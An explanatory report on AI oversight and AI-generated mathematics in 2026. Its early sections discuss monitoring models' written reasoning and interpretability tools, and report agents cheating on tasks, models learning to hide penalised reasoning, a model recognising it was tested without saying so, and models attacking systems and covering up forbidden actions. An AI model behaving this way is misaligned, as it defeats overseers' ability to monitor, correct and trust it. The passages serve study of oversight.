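Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text to catch misbehaviour. In the second alignment study, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this might not be true of future models.

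Further training can make the text less useful. In Kirchner's experiment, rewarding only correct answers made the model's solutions hard to read. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that developers cannot safely fix the problem by punishing reasoning they dislike, since OpenAI found that penalising bad thoughts teaches models to hide them.

Models may also need less written reasoning to solve problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two leading companies have seen the same problem in their newest models, though this doesn't show how quickly it will get worse. Written reasoning takes computing time, so competition will probably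 favour models that can do without it.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have a greater need to look inside the network. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, which also gives companies a commercial reason to look. For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour.

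On 3 December 2026 the team said it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that a complete account has proved difficult and that current models need attention now. Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. The team also wants to monitor models from the inside as their written reasoning becomes less reliable, and to predict how training will affect their behaviour.

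This can be read as giving up on understanding under time pressure. New models keep arriving, and a team that plans 18 months ahead will struggle to justify work that might take ten years. Important theories often come from research whose use nobody could have foreseen. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, which comes largely from how fast Anthropic and its rivals build models.

But the team has also found a method that gives people useful information sooner. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns the network's internal values into a written description, and the second tries to recover the values from the description alone. If the second succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. In a pre-release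 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

The training rewards recovering the values and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or clear, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools are the basis of monitors Anthropic already uses, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

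Full explanation may also be closer than the team thinks. Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron. The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of the neuron responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

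Other researchers doubt that this changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. A researcher may know what each neuron responds to and still not know how millions of them together produce a proof or a plan to cheat.

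Time pressure seems to explain the 18-month limit better than it explains the choice of method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from near-complete explanation, partly because progress was disappointing, so Anthropic's team might have changed its methods even without a race. But the change lowers the aim. A monitor that flags possible test awareness in a model can help prevent harm, while an explicit model of the network would also let people predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Anthropic is keeping some basic research on how models think and generalise, which may eventually lead back to that larger goal.

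### Safety cases and reviews

While researchers settle for partial explanations, companies are adding formal checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, based on evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an aspiration because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

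A safety case needs an argument its readers can follow, even if no one can explain how the model works. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says it keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment, and reviews them before staff can use them and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. None of these measures requires an explanation of how the model works. OpenAI's September guidelines come closer to requiring one in their section on investigating incidents, because an investigator has to look for a cause.

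Without an explanation, a safety case has to rely heavily on tests. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The estimate holds outside the tests only if the model behaves the same way there, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested. Aircraft engineers can supplement their tests with models of how metal bends and cracks, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

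OpenAI has since proposed that all leading laboratories pass shared safety checks before they exceed agreed levels of capability. The first would test how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). This could become something close to a comprehension requirement, because a company whose models stopped writing readable reasoning would have to restore it or find another way to monitor them. But the proposal does not set a passing mark, and a company might pass by using an AI monitor that no human understands either. OpenAI argues for common rules partly because a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, which was also Leike's argument for enforcing the same standard on everyone.

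California law and the EU's AI Act already require risk assessments, and OpenAI has a framework for them. It covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The framework focuses on the harm a model could cause, so a company could presumably comply without understanding all the research behind the model.

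## Mathematics from January to October 2026

Mathematicians have no regulator, and for a long time they hardly needed a written rule that someone must understand a proof, because whoever found one could nearly always explain it. Even Appel and Haken could explain the plan of their four-colour proof. By mid-2026 it was no longer safe to assume this. Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a website listing Paul Erdős's problems had collected dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many were probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters said they were not qualified to check them.

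### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June put the old custom in writing. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, where about 60 people from ten countries discussed the mechanization of mathematics. A smaller working group then spent eight months drafting the text. The group listed five values of mathematical research and a threat to each:

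| What mathematicians value | What the working group fears |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and show why a conclusion is true | AI produces plausible but wrong arguments, which put reviewers under growing pressure |
| Named authors take credit and responsibility | Models often fail to cite the human work they draw on |
| Anyone can check an argument, in principle without proprietary equipment | Hiring and funding may favour people with access to companies' tools |
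| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth and difficulty | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper |
| Mathematicians build up understanding and choose their own questions | Questions may get priority because AI can answer them, and understanding may be lost for good |

The complaint about press releases is the most relevant to competition. The working group objects that companies seek publicity "on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate the results. In the worked example of a race, the prize went to whoever published first. For an AI company, much of the prize is publicity, which it gets on the day of the announcement, and an explanation six months later adds little to it.

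The working group's remedies are voluntary. It asks individual mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to consider whether keeping to these values may be "worth a delay in obtaining results". That delay is a legibility tax, and a mathematician who accepts it alone may lose to one who doesn't. A journal could solve that problem by setting the same rule for all its authors. But the group says only that such rules "might include" human descriptions of central arguments and outside review before submission.

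More than 2,600 people have signed the declaration. Their support and the International Mathematical Union's endorsement matter to universities and journals but much less to AI companies. The working group concedes that mathematicians have "no comparable role" in corporate decisions. The companies are so interested in mathematics, the group explains, because proof assistants work without human help, which lets developers generate and check vast numbers of problems to train their models.

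### Tao's five stages

Tao's essay, dated 18 August, is based on a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level work, and then asks what mathematicians want when they try to solve a problem. The obvious answer is as many solutions as possible. Tao finds that this is not enough, and improves the answer four times, which turns one stage into five:

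1. Find a proof. If people counted only solutions, they would get many wrong ones. Mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email.
2. Verify it. Proof assistants make this much easier, but a proof can pass even if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the AI.
3. Write it up clearly. AI-written papers have almost perfect grammar, but often dwell on trivial steps, hurry past the new ideas and fail to relate the result to earlier work.
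4. Get it digested and accepted. Other mathematicians have to study the result, decide that they value it and use it in their own work.
5. Give it its definitive form. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and teach it to students as part of the subject.

Authors and their tools can't complete the last two stages without other people. Tao considers the final stage the most valuable. AI companies benefit from it too, since their models learned mathematics from theories that people spent centuries organizing. A company that floods mathematicians with undigested proofs may therefore harm its own future training data. This probably won't restrain companies, because the harm is spread across all of them and training on machine-checked problems could make textbooks less important.

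Mathematicians rarely had to spell out these stages, because progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, which attracted other researchers, who taught it to students and found other uses for it. The number of solved problems was therefore a convenient proxy for all of this. Tao expects the proxy to fail under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it can easily score well on a measure without delivering what people wanted the measure to track. AI companies also profit from achievements they can quote, and a solved problem is easier to quote than a well-organised theory.

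In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August. The problems are written in Lean, and AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. A system could presumably get a perfect score without anyone reading any of its proofs.

When the stages run at different speeds, proofs pile up between them. Suppose AI systems find ten proofs a week, and mathematicians can verify four, write up two and digest one. After a year, 312 proofs are waiting for verification, 104 verified proofs are waiting for a write-up, and 52 readable ones are waiting for digestion. If better software doubles the rate of verification, the first pile shrinks to 104 but the second grows to 312, so the total backlog is still 468. Tao calls this "proof indigestion", and expects journals, prizes and hiring rules to work badly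 because their designers assumed proofs would be scarce.

Tao cites one controlled test, the First Proof project, instead of arguing over how capable AI is. Its organisers collect research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but never posted online. For the second batch, they gave ten problems to four AI systems, using models that were public by 28 May, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and quality of writing. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, though each system may have solved fewer than seven. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Since the referees also judged the writing, the passing answers show that AI can sometimes complete both the first and third of Tao's stages.

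Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and organising what others have found. He also proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete even if a proof assistant has accepted it.

### Releases from May to early September

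The year's first famous result was fairly approachable. On 20 May, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI announced a result on the planar unit distance problem, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large n the number can't grow much faster than n, and OpenAI's model disproved this. A disproof only has to describe arrangements with too many pairs, so readers have a definite object to study. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* calls the solution clever, and adds that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove another old claim, the Jacobian conjecture.

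*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published on 1 August, solves ten problems that had been unsolved for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a formal proof of each in Lean. The manuscripts come to 249 pages, or about 25 per result, which a specialist can reasonably be expected to read. Anthropic took similar care that month with a result on the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It supplied a paper and a formal proof, and brought in outside reviewers.

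The next release was much more of a race. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar questions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The model proved that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. The core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite.

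OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the company's own account of its proof. OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay problems. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to formalise it in Lean, and OpenAI published both the formal proof and a written one two days later. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages as they worked. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly four working years to read them, so how the agents found the proof is opaque in practice, even though the written proof is not.

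The rumours concerned Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Willison (2026) summarises Buckmaster's side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The two had worked on related problems for almost a year, made a breakthrough on 15 August, and hastily published their results when OpenAI announced its own. OpenAI had offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because his employer is a competitor. Besides delaying readers' understanding of the proof, competition may therefore have deprived them of a better explanation, since Alpöge was one of the people best prepared to give one.

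Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the proof was correct. According to Scientific American, the Clay problem is solved as written, but many experts imagine it without an outside force, and nobody knows whether the proof would work without one. Some may say that the model found a loophole. Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from two earlier mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. A proof assistant cannot settle either dispute. To do that, people have to understand the argument well enough to see what the force does in it and whose ideas it uses.

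The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and raised questions about authorship and credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute was more reserved. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and expressed hope for "waves of new human understanding" as people analysed the proof.

### An explanation owed after publication

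OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. It published no details at first, because it was still considering how to inform mathematicians. It had asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), another member, stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members take no payment and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

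AGMAI received over 600 replies to a survey and published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026. *Responsible Release* begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then restates the traditional norm that a paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It says a mathematician who fully understands an AI-made result should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way.

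AGMAI departs from the norm by advising companies to release results that nobody understands as soon as possible. The companies should then take responsibility for ensuring that understanding follows, partly by paying for it. Independent non-profit institutions would distribute the money, and mathematicians would decide what to study. Tao would instead have such a proof wait until someone can explain it. A good argument for early release is that other people may otherwise spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. The risk is that a company has less reason to pay for an explanation once it has had the publicity.

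### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A week later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the release. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems are fully solved and another 27% are solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. They include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics.

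Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results, unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, needed only one prompt to one agent. The average result used about three hours of computing time from an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly price that computing time at $100 to $1,000.

A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the problems but a smaller share of the papers, because many problems have more than one paper. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 formally checked manuscripts out of 722, or 22%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics, and 17 out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the mistakes people had found in four days.

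The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The proof takes 199 pages, but the theorem's statement takes nine lines of Lean and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so a mathematician can quickly see that the program checked the right claim. Understanding the proof takes longer, and readers had only about six weeks before an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the full hypothesis. Some may now wonder whether the proof of the weaker result is still worth studying.

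Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The paper is 62 pages long and relies on two other new papers in the release, so anyone who wants to understand it has to read those too. In a large release, other proofs can quickly come to depend on one that people have not yet absorbed.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's recommendations, but it met them only in part. The mathematician Henry Wilton said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that, at a glance, the write-ups "vary wildly in quality".

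| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Papers that follow the conventions of the field and cite related work | 722 papers of uneven quality, with a promise of better citations and exposition in future releases |
| The prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten results |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete for 42% of the problems |
| An account of how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
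| A repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository of OpenAI's own, while it looks for alternatives |

The August release was better on most of these points, with ten results instead of 372. People had helped prepare each manuscript, and every result had a formal proof. OpenAI could have kept to that standard in October by releasing fewer results at a time, but AGMAI had also asked for results as soon as possible. The two requests conflict when a model can solve hundreds of problems in a few weeks.

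### Whether clearer papers would be enough

Many mathematicians responded to the October release with both awe and alarm. Wilton cares about at least 13 of the problems and expects that checking and understanding the proofs will take months. He compares the release to a tsunami and complains that OpenAI named no authors and submitted nothing to journals, which would have helped people absorb the results. Nicholas Williams also expects this to take a while, and writes that "the end goal must always be human understanding". Henry Bradford worries that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. If he is right, the backlog will grow because more proofs will arrive and fewer people will be able to read them.

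At a rough estimate of one month per problem, one person would need 31 years to work through the October release. A group of 100 specialists could work through it in about four months, but they would have to put aside their own research, and another release could arrive before they finished.

Some experts recognised what they were reading in much less than a month. On the night of the release, Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". When an AI system builds on ideas people already have, those people can start explaining its proofs almost at once. This is encouraging, but it depends on the right expert being available and the new ideas not being too strange.

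A more relaxed view is that the bad write-ups are a temporary nuisance. AGMAI says that language models can already substantially improve a first draft with little effort, so the companies should do this before they publish. Tao expects AI to become considerably better at exposition. The First Proof results and Kim and Lee's experiment with a separate translator also suggest that the problem will pass. OpenAI has a commercial reason to improve too, since unreadable papers are a poor advertisement for a system meant to be used for writing.

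But Tao also argues that a paper can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. These show a reader where to slow down. AI can remove them along with the typos, which leaves a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". As a young man, Tao struggled angrily through Jean Bourgain's papers, and that taught him how Bourgain thought. But Tao is only one reader, and an exceptional one, and most students would probably have preferred a clearer paper. A model could perhaps also learn to mark the hard steps.

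The stronger objection is that the stages come in order, so clearing one can move the backlog to the next. In the example with ten proofs a week, perfect write-ups would empty the second pile, but if people still digested one result a week, the proofs would wait in the third. Clear papers also speed up digestion, so the backlog would shrink somewhat, but it would disappear only if people could learn new mathematics as fast as AI produces it. The shortage of readers therefore looks more lasting than bad writing, which is probably temporary.

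### Prize and journal rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute did not change its rules in response to these events. Its current *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* date from September 2018. The two-year wait starts when a solution appears in a suitable refereed publication, so posting it on a company's website is not enough. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, but the institute does not accept claims and decides for itself which published solutions to consider. If nobody gets the proof published in a journal, the institute would have to relax its conditions to award the prize.

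The Clay Mathematics Institute must also decide whether the proof, with its outside force, satisfactorily answers the official question, which allows a force. For most of the seven problems, the institute's rules allow a small award when a counterexample shows only that the question needs rewording. That option does not cover Navier–Stokes, where the institute evaluates an answer in either direction as a full solution. It can also share a prize with mathematicians whose earlier work was crucial to a solution, so Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba could receive part of it.

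These rules protect understanding from haste, because being ahead of competitors doesn't shorten the two-year wait. But they have little influence on a company that doesn't want the million dollars. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote that the "unhurried nature" of its process remained valuable and again announced no new rules.

The Leiden working group notes that many journals, publishers and professional bodies already have guidelines on how authors should report their use of AI tools. These disclosures help a referee decide where to look for mistakes, but authors can fully disclose their AI use and still not understand the proof.

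Universities may have more power to reward explanation, because they decide whom to hire. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that a human who had found one October proof would get "an instant Fields Medal". That is the best-known prize in mathematics, and nobody wins it for explaining someone else's proof. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts, and that publishers make room for exposition and databases. The participants also want formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts in charge of the formal libraries. Departments could adopt some of the suggestions on hiring immediately.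 The participants left a fuller discussion of publication for a possible later summit.

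## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November and December 2026

OpenAI's October results all came with papers, though some were badly written. On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consisted entirely of computer code. In August, after Anthropic's result on the zeta function, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had described the hypothesis as no closer to being solved. Mathematicians were confident within a day that the new proof was correct, but two weeks later nobody had published an explanation of its hardest step.

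### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function adds up 1/nˢ over all the positive whole numbers n. When s is 2, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same answer, so the function contains information about the primes. Mathematicians later extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and are easy to explain. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of 1/2.

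The zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected spacing. A standard formula estimates that there are 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. If the hypothesis is true, that error can't be more than about 1.1 million. A zero with real part 3/4 would let the errors grow roughly like x^(3/4), which is a billion when x is a trillion.

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

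### Checking and shortening the code

Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about any AI-made proof in Lean, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. On 21 November the communities that develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, answered all four. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives these answers:

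- **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people had compiled it and got the same result.
- **Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?** Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical.
- **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it.

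Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind the final theorems and found no errors. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumptions. It took 16 years to reach the same certainty about the Kepler conjecture.

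Early reports made the proof sound even less readable than it was. Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages, and several newsletters repeated the figure. A few days later he admitted it was a joke. He had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable, so he made the document as long as possible. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages, which would still take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

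The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to the difficulty of its ideas. Claude also wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic reports took 13 million lines, even though number theorists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Much of the length of both formal proofs probably comes from Claude's wordy style and from background theory that Mathlib lacks.

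On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and Rubinstein's checks of it finished the next day without errors. A second edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about five months of full-time work, compared with more than 20 years for the original, though a person could follow every line and still not see why the argument works.

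### Why people still have to read the statement

Lean cannot confirm that the theorem as written is the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to. If someone had carelessly restricted the statement to zeros with a real part above 1, it would be trivially true because there are no such zeros, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

This risk was small for the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to suit Claude's argument.

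The statements about L-functions needed more care because they came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that changing a single symbol could make the theorem false. The theorem covers zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0 and less than 1, and it would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0. One of the L-functions is the zeta function multiplied by 1 − 3⁻ˢ, a factor that is zero at s = 0 and at infinitely many other points with real part 0. A number theorist can check the statements quickly because they take up only twenty-odd lines.

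### How the argument works

An online atlas of the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate concerns sums over the primes, of which the simplest is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the overall trend, so G(y) measures how far the primes depart from it. When y is a million, the sum is about 12.24 million, and if the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) is within about 50 of zero.

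Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to G(y), and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A real part of 0.8 would produce a wave that grows like y^0.8, much faster than the y^0.5 that the hypothesis allows. The proof rules out such waves in three stages:

1. **Arithmetic.** Alpöge and Claude combine sums like G(y) and show that the combination stays below a ceiling that grows only slightly faster than y^0.5. They show this for long ranges, such as a million to a billion, and can find such ranges as far out as they like.
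2. **Analysis.** If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above 1/2, its wave would eventually break through the ceiling in one of these ranges. The weights in the combination are positive, which prevents the wave from cancelling out. So there is no such zero.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros that the hypothesis concerns come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second stage rules out. Every real part must therefore be exactly 1/2.

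The difficulty is in the first stage, which Alpöge traces to Sergei Stepanov's work on an analogous problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted an upper limit on the number of points that satisfy an equation, so he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated five times at each point, there can be at most 20 points.

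Repeated zeros of a polynomial are closely tied to its derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude got a similar effect from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another defined on a different space. Each lift plays the role of one more repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Claude needed a huge amount of existing theory to control such a chain. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

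### What people could explain by early December

Alpöge could not explain all of this. He had supplied the original analogy and steered the work, but he has little expertise in the theory behind the chains of lifts. He wrote that for those parts he was paraphrasing an AI summary that "might make zero sense".

Rubinstein wrote a guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, posting a 164-page version on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two supporting estimates, which he proves from published theorems. He also works through the simplest case of the construction in full. He reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so the inequality remains unproved in the guide.

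*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a shorter derivation. It needs the upper limit to hold only on average, and only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would still have a detectable effect at those points. Holtz reduces the rest of the proof to a single arithmetic estimate but does not derive it. This lowers the number of unproved hypotheses from 13 to one, but proving that one could take as much work as proving all 13.

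| Part of the proof | What people have explained | What the machine has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the theorem | All of it | That the code proves exactly this statement |
| Steps from the estimate to the hypothesis | All of it, in the atlas and by Rubinstein and Holtz | These steps separately, and the whole proof |
| The estimate itself | The main idea, the simplest case and a list of what remains | The whole proof, but only some of the pieces separately |

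Mathematicians have known for over a century that a good enough limit on the primes' irregularity would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knew how to prove one. Claude's proof of such a limit is new, and it is also the part that remains unexplained. Readers of Rubinstein or Holtz can see which limit Claude proved, but they still have to trust the Lean check that it holds.

Another project, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, maps all the original files and labels each with a field of mathematics. A classifier assigns the labels, which match those a language model gives after reading the file only about half the time, so the map is a rough guide at best.

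### Why Alpöge released it when he did

Alpöge wrote that everything had come together late on a Sunday night, apparently five days before the release. He messaged Dario Amodei to ask whether he could announce the result, and learned of an unspecified "constraint to respect". He called the timing "horrible", denied an "obvious cynical view" of it without saying what that view was, and took sole responsibility for not waiting any longer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, mentions Anthropic's stock market flotation, the biggest in history, so some readers may have suspected that the company wanted the publicity.

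This is better evidence of impatience than of a race. Alpöge named no rival who was close to a proof. But OpenAI had published a result on the zeros six weeks earlier, and he recognised in its work an idea related to the one he was developing. OpenAI had also beaten him and Tristan Buckmaster to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, though according to Williams the two announced a stronger solution on the day of the Riemann release. Alpöge had good reason to think that someone else might soon prove the hypothesis, whether or not this affected his decision.

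He did what we would predict from the worked example of a race. Explaining the proof would have taken months or years, and a rival might have needed only weeks. Lean had also removed most of the penalty for publishing a proof that people didn't understand. Waiting would have delayed other mathematicians too, since Rubinstein and Holtz could not have started work on a proof they had never seen.

### A human-written proof released a year early

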